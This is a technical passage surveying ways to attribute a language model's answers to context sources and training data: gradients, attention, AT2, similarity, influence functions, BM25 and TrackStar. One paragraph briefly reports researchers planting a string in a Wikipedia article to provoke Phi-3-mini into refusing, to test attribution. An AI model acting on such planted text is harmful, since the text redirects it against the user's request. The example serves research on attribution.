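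Despite these theorems, all these methods correctly identify the behaviour of a linear model. For sufficiently small changes to the input, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can reliably distinguish an input that matters from one that doesn't, while complete and linear methods still can't. For larger changes, a user can run the model many times with altered inputs. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect more than 90 per cent of the cases where the output depends on the features, with no false alarms.

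The result applies less directly to deciding whether to keep or delete a source, because it concerns features that can take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few, while a source in an ablation is only present or absent. One extra run is also enough to measure the effect of deleting a single source. But the advice to state the question first and then test it directly also applies to sources.

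### MIRAGE: gradients for retrieved documents

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to produce citations. Its method, MIRAGE, first finds the tokens in the answer that depend on the retrieved documents. It compares the model's predictions for each token with and without the documents, and selects the token if the difference is unusually large, by default at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer.

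MIRAGE then looks for the words in the context behind each selected token. Suppose that the museum model selects "nine" with the sources and would have written "six" without them. The score of a context token with embedding cⱼ is

$$a_j = \lVert \nabla_{c_j} \left[ p(\text{nine}) - p(\text{six}) \right] \rVert$$

with both probabilities computed from the full context. A small change to a high-scoring token would strongly affect the model's preference for "nine" over "six". MIRAGE keeps the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top 5 per cent, and cites the documents that contain them.

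The initial comparison ablates the whole context. This removes all copies of a repeated fact together, so Sources 1 to 3 can't mask one another's effect as they do in leave-one-out. But if the model learned the closing time in training, its prediction of "nine" will hardly change, and MIRAGE may not select that token. The default threshold is relative to the other tokens in the answer, so a token can pass it even when the context had little effect on any token in the answer.

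Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on 1,144 question-and-document cases in five languages, for which people had judged whether each document supported the answer. MIRAGE's results matched those judgments in 83.4 per cent of cases, or 86.7 per cent with a threshold tuned on 142 labelled examples. An entailment checker with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2 per cent with everything first translated into English, and 68.0 per cent without translation.

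They also compared MIRAGE's citations in longer answers with those that two models wrote themselves, using an entailment checker as the judge. MIRAGE raised the combined score for precision and recall from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr 7B, but only from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2 7B, where precision fell from 37.9 to 26.2.

The people and the checker in these tests judged whether a document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it, and Qi and colleagues describe the results as evidence of plausibility. They offer individual examples as evidence of faithfulness. In one, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a passage which says that a code can stop the siren after an accidental alarm. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as correct because the passage doesn't support the claim. But the claim looks like a misreading of the passage,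 in which case the passage did contribute and MIRAGE missed it. Deleting the passage and recomputing the probability of the sentence would have helped to show whether it contributed.

### Recent tests on language models

Gradient methods face another difficulty when a model generates text one token at a time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that scores must be computed at each step, where noise can accumulate, and that score distributions can vary greatly between methods. It proposes combining gradients with attention.

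Neither gradients nor attention alone consistently scores higher when the two are compared. *ICE* (2026) evaluated both on seven models in six languages. For LFM2 in French, gradients scored 73.4 per cent on the paper's measure of faithfulness and attention scored 59.6. For a Qwen model in German, attention scored slightly higher, at 82.7 to 80.4. As with deletion and masking earlier, the results for both methods depended on the way words were removed from the input.

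A method can also score well on removal tests and still miss words that matter. *DMDIntel* (2026) masked the words that each method ranked highest and recorded how far a classifier's accuracy fell. On HateXplain, a hate-speech detection dataset, integrated gradients caused large drops by picking out explicitly abusive terms, but they had lower recall, which *DMDIntel* attributes to their overlooking words that matter only in context. The paper promotes a rival method, but the pattern is plausible because, if a few words are enough to change the classification, a method can score well by finding only those.

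The gradient norm seems to have little advantage for approximating leave-one-out, since it was one of the baselines that Liu and colleagues outperformed with AttriBoT.

### Where gradients are the right tool

The main practical advantage of a plain gradient is that the compute it requires hardly depends on the number of sources. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass, while leave-one-out takes a separate run for every source. MIRAGE takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each token it selects. But backpropagation requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

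Gradients are useful for deciding what to ablate. An engineer can rank hundreds of sources by gradient, delete the top ten one at a time and report only the measured effects. A saturated source could fall outside the top ten, so it would be wise to also delete a few low-ranked sources and groups of sources that repeat the same fact.

Some questions are about sensitivity itself. An engineer who stores embeddings with fewer digits to save memory changes each one slightly, and gradients indicate where the rounding errors could affect the output most. Gradients are useful in the same way for noise in images and sound recordings, where small changes to the input are common. Removal scores would be a poor guide in these cases, because a source can be essential to the answer and still tolerate a good deal of noise.

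## Attention and similarity: what the model looked at and what the answer resembles

Attention weights take even less computation than gradients, because the model calculates them anyway whenever it writes a response.

A language model has many layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own set of weights, which are never negative and add up to 1 for each new token. Let α_ℓh(i, j) be the weight that head h in layer ℓ gives to context token i while the model predicts response token j. The attention this head pays to a source s is then

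$$a_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{j=1}^{|R|} \sum_{i \in s} \alpha_{\ell h}(i, j)$$

where |R| is the number of tokens in the response. To get one score per source, researchers usually average this quantity over all heads and layers. Liu and colleagues add up the weights instead, which produces the same ranking. Since the formula sums over the tokens of a source, a long source can score high even if each of its tokens gets little attention.

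### The dispute of 2019

People presented attention weights as explanations before today's language models existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on an older kind of network, the BiLSTM. A BiLSTM reads a text in both directions and gives each word a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. A single attention layer averages these lists, and the network makes its prediction from the average.

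Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights are faithful, meaning that they show why the model made its prediction. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

The weights failed the first test. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. Across their datasets, attention weights had average correlations of 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out scores. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other.

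For the second test, Jain and Wallace looked for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model attended strongly to "waste". They found weights that favoured other words, such as "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01, where 0 means negative. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

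Different attention weights can produce the same prediction. When there are only two possible answers, each word in effect supplies one number, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of those numbers. If three words supply 4, 2 and 0, putting all the weight on the second gives an average of 2, and so does splitting the weight equally between the first and third. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, point out that reviews in one of the datasets average 179 tokens, so there are many ways to reach the same result.

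Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the second test, in which Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model unchanged. This did not show that any trained model would attend in that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. They succeeded, although the weights differed from the originals less than those Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, one such model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69.

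Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention at all. On two news datasets, forcing the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01. They argued that attention is not an explanation when a model doesn't need it. Changing the weights could hardly affect the predictions on these datasets, so they could not help settle the question.

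Next they gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores on two sets of hospital records and two sets of film reviews, SST (single sentences) and IMDb (whole reviews).

| Weights used by the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
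| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the alternatives on every dataset except anaemia, where the two were about equal. The original weights had evidently highlighted informative words. But this doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words, since a doctor's list of informative words might help the simpler model just as much.

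The two papers also disagreed about what an explanation has to be. Jain and Wallace held that if two sets of attention weights yield the same prediction, neither can show why the model made it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. If an explanation only has to be plausible, finding another does not count against it. They conceded that their own results should worry anyone who expects attention to reveal the one faithful explanation.

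Neither paper's search for alternative weights shows whether the original weights were faithful, because both searches test what would have happened if the model had attended elsewhere. If the museum model reads the hour from Source 1, moving its attention to Source 2 would produce the same answer, but the model would still have read Source 1 in the original run. Attention weights describe that original run, so they could in principle distinguish between repeated sources, which ablations cannot. But they would have to track the flow of information closely, and the weak correlations give little reason to assume that they do.

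*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants a faithful score for each input token would choose attention over saliency methods, which researchers designed for that purpose. The challenge is reasonable, although gradients also have faults and take more computation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter had called for tests with people. Akula and Zhu (2022) ran one in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, using only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance. They tested whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, and concluded that attention was unsuitable as an explanation even for these tasks. Trust is a poor guide to faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge shows, so this result is mainly evidence against the usefulness of attention displays.

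### Why a large weight can have a small effect

An attention weight is only one factor in what a head passes on. The head multiplies it by numbers derived from the token, called the token's value. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01 adds 0.009 to the result, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5.

Attention can also mislead because the information at a token's position may come from other tokens. By the middle layers, the numbers at the word "museum" in Source 5 can contain information from every earlier source, so a head that attends to Source 5 might be retrieving the closing time given in Source 1. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM mixed information between words in this way. When they replaced it with an encoder that handles each word separately, the average correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

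The same mixing can hide a source that matters. If the model applies the style instruction in Source 4 while processing the question, the response tokens can get the instruction from the question's tokens without attending to Source 4. Attention rollout is meant to trace such indirect routes. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it, the method averages the heads in each layer to get a table A of weights between tokens, replaces A with 0.5A + 0.5I, and multiplies the tables of successive layers. The identity matrix I represents the information that each token carries forward unchanged.

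Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, a question token attends to Source 4 with a weight of 0.5, and in the second, the response attends to that token with a weight of 0.8. Rollout halves both weights and multiplies them, so Source 4 gets a score of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, although the response never attends to it directly. But rollout still treats weights as amounts of information and counts all heads in a layer equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it predicted the effects of removing sources less well than the simple average did.

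A disadvantage of averaging is that it combines heads that do different things. For example, one head might copy facts and give 0.5 of its attention to Source 1 and 0.1 to Source 5, while another follows the general topic and gives 0.1 to Source 1 and 0.7 to Source 5. The average is 0.3 for Source 1 and 0.4 for Source 5, so the irrelevant source ranks higher. Using only the copying head would reverse the order, but someone would have to identify it first.

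### Fitting attention to ablations

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use ablations to find the useful heads. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient θ_ℓh and scores a source by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here L is the number of layers and H the number of heads in each. Equal coefficients would give the simple average, and training starts from there. It then proceeds as follows:

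1. Collect 2,000 examples, each with a prompt and the model's response.
2. For each example, make 32 random ablations and record the logits of the original response, as in ContextCite. The researchers exclude a source by blocking attention to it, leaving its text in place.
3. Predict the outcome of each ablation by adding up the scores of the sources that remain.
4. Adjust the coefficients to make the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded logits.

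ContextCite fits a separate surrogate model for each response, with one weight per source. AT2 fits one coefficient per attention head and reuses them for every later response from that language model. Scoring a new response then only requires reading the attention weights and adding them up.

In one of the paper's examples, the model is given an account of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. It adds in its response that he scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in the nineteenth layer attended strongly to exactly those numbers, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. The average over all heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. AT2's scores were similar to those of a surrogate model fitted to 256 ablations of this one response.

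The broader results were similar. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and three sets of questions, using 400 examples from each dataset. They measured how much the log-probability of a sentence fell when they removed its five highest-scored sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradient norms, and about as well as surrogate models that used many ablations per response. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly.

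AT2 also did about equally well whether it learned from examples of the task itself or from a general collection of instructions. The researchers also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers. The sources here included parts of those thoughts, and the results were similar.

AT2 and average attention start from the same attention weights, but AT2 fits them to the effects of removing sources. A raw weight describes a step inside the model and has no fixed relation to how the output would change without the source. The fitted score estimates that change, so it is contributive, and further ablations can test its accuracy.

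AT2 uses most of its compute in training, which takes about 64,000 forward passes (2,000 examples with 32 ablations each), plus the work of fitting the coefficients. Scoring a response takes less than half the time of a single forward pass, even when the program has to recalculate attention weights that the software didn't store. A surrogate model needs at least 32 passes per response for similar accuracy. By that count, AT2 takes less compute overall after roughly 2,000 responses, so it suits a busy search service better than a researcher with fifty responses to examine.

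The researchers also used AT2 to shorten contexts on HotpotQA, where two passages contain what the model needs and most of the others are distractions. They kept only the highest-scored passages and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than selecting passages by average attention or by surrogate models with 32 ablations. They had trained AT2 for this test on other HotpotQA questions, which may have helped.

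AT2 still has several of attention's weaknesses. It adds up separate scores, so it can't represent sources that work only in combination or make each other redundant. Attention also contributes to the model's whole prediction, not just the token that appears in the response. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 would probably attend to tokens relevant to both. If it then writes "cat", the tokens that made "dog" more likely may still get high scores.

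AT2 also learns only the relative effects of sources, not their absolute size, because its training objective is a correlation, which stays the same if every prediction is multiplied by ten. If the museum model already learned the closing time during training, removing Source 1 has no effect, but heads that usually copy facts may still attend to it, giving it a high score. An engineer who needs to know whether a source mattered at all should therefore remove the highest-scored sources and measure the change.

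AT2 also requires access to the model's internals, and each model needs its own coefficients. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B they were spread more evenly.

### Resemblance to the answer

Similarity scores require no access to the model at all. A program passes the source and the response through a sentence-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u is the list for the source and r the list for the response, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

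$$\text{similarity}(s, R) = \frac{u \cdot r}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The embedding model is usually small and separate from the model that wrote the response. Liu and colleagues call similarity a "model-agnostic baseline" because the score would be the same whichever model had produced the text. The score therefore can't show whether the model took the hour from Source 1 or from its training.

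In the museum example, Source 5 ("Friday evenings at the museum are popular") contributes nothing to the response. But if we write the response as a full claim, "The museum closes at nine in the evening on Fridays", Source 5 mentions the same place, day and time of day. It should be fairly similar to the response, perhaps more so than Source 2, which gives the closing time without mentioning the museum. Source 4 ("Write all times of day in words, not figures") would probably be the least similar, although it is the only source whose removal changes the wording.

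A question from HotpotQA presents a similar difficulty. It asks which artist worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and the answer is Steven Wilson. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied ContextCite to the answer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the sentence with the highest score was "It was released by Kscope Music Records on 26 September 2011." An embedding of this sentence alone can't capture that "It" refers to Wilson's album. Another sentence in the context, about a King Crimson box set, could easily get a higher similarity score because it names the band twice, even though it doesn't mention Wilson.

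A source can influence a response without resembling it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted a string of characters in a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake in New York to provoke a refusal, then asked Phi-3-mini to summarise the article. The model refused, but it also refused without the string. ContextCite traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. A polite refusal shares almost no words or meaning with that sentence, so a similarity measure would probably miss it.

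Similarity doesn't establish support either. "The museum closes at 8 pm on Fridays" contradicts the answer but differs from a supporting sentence by one number, so the two are likely to have similar embeddings. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, whereas entailment is not. Searching training data for passages that share words with an output has the same problem.

Similarity works best as a substitute for support or contribution when the answer closely restates one passage, the other passages are about different subjects, and the model did not learn the fact in training. The passage that resembles the answer then probably supports it and is probably the one the model used. Similarity is less reliable when many passages share a topic, the answer combines several facts, or the source is an instruction.

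Liu and colleagues tested similarity under fairly favourable conditions, on three datasets of questions about documents. They measured how well each method found the sources with unusually high leave-one-out scores in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. AttriBoT combined accuracy and speed better than similarity did on all three datasets, and some versions of it were faster than computing the embeddings. There is little reason to estimate contribution by similarity when a small model from the same family is available.

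Similarity is still useful when an engineer has no access to the model or has too many sources to test. A program can embed the sources in advance, compare them with each response, and pass only the closest matches to an entailment checker or an ablation method. Instructions such as Source 4 should bypass this filter, because it would probably discard them before anyone measured their effect.

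## Training examples: influence versus stating the fact

So far the sources have been parts of the context. If the museum model can give the closing time without any context, it must have learned it from training examples. Some training examples changed the model's answer, and some state that the museum closes at nine on Fridays. A developer who wants to correct an answer by editing the training data needs the examples that changed it, and a reader looking for evidence needs the ones that state the fact.

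### Retraining without an example

The influence of a training example z on a query q (a prompt together with its answer) is the difference that leaving z out of training would make. Worledge and colleagues use the same comparison in their definition of contributive attribution. If θ* stands for the weights after training on all n examples, and θ₋z for the weights after training on all of them except z, the influence is

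$$L(\theta_{-z}, q) - L(\theta^*, q)$$

where L is the loss, here the negative log-probability of the answer. A positive value means that the answer would be less probable without z.

Measuring this directly takes one training run for every example, and a language model can have hundreds of millions of examples. The measurements would also be noisy, because random differences between training runs often outweigh the effect of a single example, as Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*. Retraining on many subsets of the data and averaging the results gives more consistent scores, but it takes too much compute for a large model.

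### Estimating the effect with influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out an example from a single trained model. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the estimate as follows:

1. Training finds the weights that minimise the average loss over the n examples. Give z a little extra importance ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε times the loss on z. Setting ε to −1/n removes z completely.
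2. At a minimum the slope is zero. The average gradient plus ε times the gradient for z must therefore be zero, whatever the value of ε.
3. When ε changes, the weights have to shift to keep this sum at zero. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Near ε = 0, the weights change at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(θ*, z).
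4. Multiplying this rate by the gradient for the query gives the rate at which the query's loss changes.
5. Multiplying again by −1/n, the change in ε that removes z, gives the estimate:

$$I(z, q) = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(\theta^*, q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta^*, z)$$

These gradients are with respect to the model's weights, not its input. If we ignore H, the score is high when the weight adjustment that makes z more probable also makes the answer to q more probable.

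Consider a model with a single weight, which is its guess for every example, and let the loss be half the squared error. Training sets the weight to the average of the examples. Suppose there are ten examples with an average of 5. Removing an example with value 9 raises the loss on a query with value 8 by 1.43. The gradient is −3 for the query and −4 for the removed example, and the curvature is 1, so the influence formula estimates the increase as 12/10, or 1.2. With a thousand examples and the same average, the true increase and the estimate are both about 0.012.

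The formula works here because the loss has one minimum and training reaches it. Neural networks usually break both assumptions. Their loss is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others, so H may have no inverse or may not describe a minimum. Developers also rarely train a network until the loss stops falling. Researchers can adjust H to make it invertible, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bae and others which found that the usual adjustments move the estimate away from the effect of removing an example and retraining.

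As with repeated sources in the context, even an exact score for a single example can miss the effect of a group, such as a thousand web pages that all give the museum's closing time. H is also too large to use directly. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller.

Swapping z and q doesn't change the formula's score, because H is symmetric. Ko and colleagues tested whether this also holds for real training. Using a simple model and three image datasets, they compared how removing a training example affected a test example with how adding the test example affected the training example. The correlations were between 0.97 and 1.00. In a neural network, single examples had too little effect, so they compared groups and found correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. This suggests that influence can be estimated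 with less computation by updating the model on the query and measuring how the loss on each training example changes. This method doesn't require a gradient for any training example.

### Searching by words

BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, ignores the model altogether. It scores a document d by the words it shares with the query q:

$$\text{BM25}(q, d) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{IDF}(w) \cdot \frac{f(w, d)}{f(w, d) + k\left(1 - b + b\, \frac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

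IDF(w) is larger for rarer words, f(w, d) is how many times w occurs in d, |d| is the document's length, and avg is the average document length. The constant k controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls how much the score drops for long documents. For the query "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", the rare word "Carleton" adds far more to a document's score than "country" does. A document that states the fact is likely to name both the college and the country, so BM25 often retrieves it.

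In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences with annotated facts, and tested facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They counted a training sentence as a correct result if it expressed the fact.

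They measured each method's performance by its mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A method scores 1 for a query if the first correct sentence is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and the MRR is the average over all queries. BM25 reached 0.78. The best method that used the model reached 0.68, although it only had to rank a small set of candidates that included all the correct sentences. It combined the similarity of the model's internal representations with TracIn, a score that compares gradients at several stages of training and leaves out H.

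But MRR measures only how well a method finds statements of the fact. It doesn't show whether those statements influenced the model.

### TrackStar and the tail-patch test

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured both. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Each method ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 facts. On average, only 2.5 of these sentences stated a given fact.

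Their own method, TrackStar, is an influence function with cheaper substitutes for H. It processes each example and each query in the same way:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to nearly all the model's weights.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, so that a few weights with large gradients don't dominate.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a table of how the compressed gradients vary together across training examples and queries. This reduces whatever the queries have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
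5. Scale the list of numbers to a length of 1.

If G(z) is the result of the first four steps, the score is the cosine similarity

$$I(z, q) = \frac{G(z) \cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z) \rVert\, \lVert G(q) \rVert}, \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

where P is the projection and √V contains the typical sizes. Without the last step, long irrelevant passages often ranked high because their gradients were large. The compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes, but a program can reuse them for every query.

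Retraining without the top-ranked examples would have required too much compute, so Chang and colleagues tested influence by training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved example and recording the change in the probability of the answer. They call this a tail-patch, and its score is the average change over the ten highest-ranked examples for each query.

The table gives the results for the Wikipedia sentences and for C4. Recall is the share of facts stated in at least one of their ten highest-ranked texts. Gecko is a text-embedding model, and TRAK is an earlier influence method.

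| Texts ranked | Method | MRR | Recall | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia | Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% |
| Wikipedia | TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Wikipedia | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |
| Wikipedia | Sentences annotated as stating the fact | – | – | +0.52% |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
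| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, but training on TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as training on BM25's. Even training on the sentences annotated as stating the fact had less effect than training on TrackStar's choices.

The model was trained on C4, which may not contain these exact Wikipedia sentences, so the first test shows which sentences would change the model, not which ones it learned from. The C4 test covers all the training data, and the difference in influence was larger there. But Chang and colleagues had no annotations for C4, so they relied on an automatic entailment checker with a 13 per cent false-positive rate and an 11 per cent false-negative rate.

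Adding an example at the end of training may not have the same effect as removing it from the start. In the museum formula, a fourth statement of the closing time would add nothing to the logit, but removing all three existing statements would lower it by 6. A web page that states a well-known fact may have little effect on a finished model, even if pages like it taught the model that fact. The tail-patch also suits TrackStar, which uses gradients from the finished model and so nearly predicts the effect of one more training step.

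### Influential examples that don't state the fact

Many of TrackStar's top results from C4 mention part of the fact. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40 per cent of the results stated the fact, and another 40 per cent matched at least part of one name. Across all facts, 62 per cent of the results matched at least part of the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages make the answer more likely in general, as when the model learns that the answer to a question about a language is often "English".

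Other results suggest how a model might guess. Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top result for that fact was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. A model that had learned to associate the name with Ethiopia could guess the country's capital. For the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top result said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes it likely, though not certain, that he spoke Dutch.

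A passage can also share only the relation with the fact being traced. For "Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney", TrackStar ranked first a passage about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. Some results seem to be plain errors, such as the top result for the city where Cadillac was founded, which was an announcement for a comics podcast.

The two kinds of ranking became more alike as models improved. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that TrackStar's MRR rose with both model size and the amount of training. They conclude that more capable models rely more on examples that state the facts. MRR might also have risen because gradients from a better model give better estimates. Tail-patch results show that the gap between the rankings remained in the largest model.

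### Retraining without a property

The tail-patch can't show what a model would have been like without certain examples. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by retraining. They trained one model on all the data and another on the same data without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the first model got a question right, they took the removed sentences to be responsible. They could then check whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly.

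Sindlinger and colleagues used small models of the same type as GPT-2, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To test a construction, they compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The subtraction helps exclude training sentences that make both test sentences more probable.

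The table gives the results for the largest models. Recovery is the share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences that had the property, averaged over the questions that only the model trained on all the data got right. The figures are for the best of three influence methods, one of them a version of TrackStar.

| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Recovery | BM25 |
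|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | lower |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% | about equal |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, in mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | lower |
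| Facts, in Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | lower |

BM25's perfect score for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" is less impressive than it looks. The correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the pronoun, so BM25 in effect searched for that pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues also used the pronouns to choose which sentences to remove, so almost any sentence BM25 found this way would count as correct.

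The same subtraction put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 gave similar scores to sentences that mention France, whether or not they also mention Paris. It did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. BM25's low figures on facts therefore don't contradict the earlier studies.

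Most of the highly ranked sentences without the property were still related to the question. For "The boy hurt himself", a related sentence might be "the boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to the boy. For "I'm not playing anymore", some sentences contained either a negation or a word like "anymore", but not both.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten Wikipedia sentences ranked highest for each question by the influence method that did best on grammar. Only 19 per cent contained both names in the fact, while 66 per cent contained just one. Some shared only the relation, such as "capital of" with a different country or no name at all. These resemble the passages that TrackStar found in C4. In a separate, overlapping count, 22 per cent of the sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of the fragments mentioned a correct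 name. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranks to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

### A poor estimate or a real difference?

When an influence method ranks statements of a fact low, either the method has estimated their influence badly or they really had little influence. MRR alone cannot distinguish the two. TRAK found almost no statements among the Wikipedia sentences, but training on the sentences it did choose had no useful effect either, so its failure is evidence of poor estimates, not of how the model learned its facts.

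Estimation errors explain part of the mismatch. When Chang and colleagues added scaling to a basic gradient method, its tail-patch score rose from 0.35 to 0.65 per cent and its MRR rose from 0.064 to 0.266. The method became better at finding both influential sentences and statements of the facts. The podcast and the sentence fragments are also signs of error.

Akyürek and colleagues invented facts about numbered entities, such as "entity-3300 was written in entity-CMXCVII", so that the model could learn them only from the examples provided. They varied the wording and wrote some numbers in Roman numerals to reduce word overlap. TracIn had a perfect MRR of 1.00 on its small set of candidates, and BM25 had 0.88. Gradients can therefore identify the examples that state a fact when the model could not have learned it from anything else.

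With real facts, other examples can affect the answer. Akyürek and colleagues also suspect saturation, since mT5 had been trained on Wikipedia before fine-tuning. If the model could already partly predict a fact, it had little left to learn from the new sentences, and their gradients would be small.

Two results suggest that the difference is also partly real, and neither depends on an influence score for the sentences that state the facts. In the first, a tail-patch test, Chang and colleagues trained the model on those sentences and found that they had less effect than the examples TrackStar retrieved. The test measures only the effect of one more training step.

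The model trained on all of Wikipedia had learned 659 of the facts that Sindlinger and colleagues tested. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, and for less common names also those that mentioned only one. A model retrained on the remaining text still learned 398 of the 659. Other text was evidently enough for many facts, though some statements may have escaped the filter because they used a different form of a name. The first model may still have learned these facts from the statements, even if the other text would have been enough, so retraining has the same difficulty with preemption as deleting sources from the context.

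The results for reflexive pronouns are harder to interpret. Removing the sentences with these pronouns lowered accuracy to chance, so as a group they clearly mattered. Yet they made up only 30 per cent of the top ten. Their share was also higher for models trained on less data, the opposite of the trend that Chang and colleagues found for facts. This looks like a poor estimate of influence, but sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee" may also have helped the model learn.

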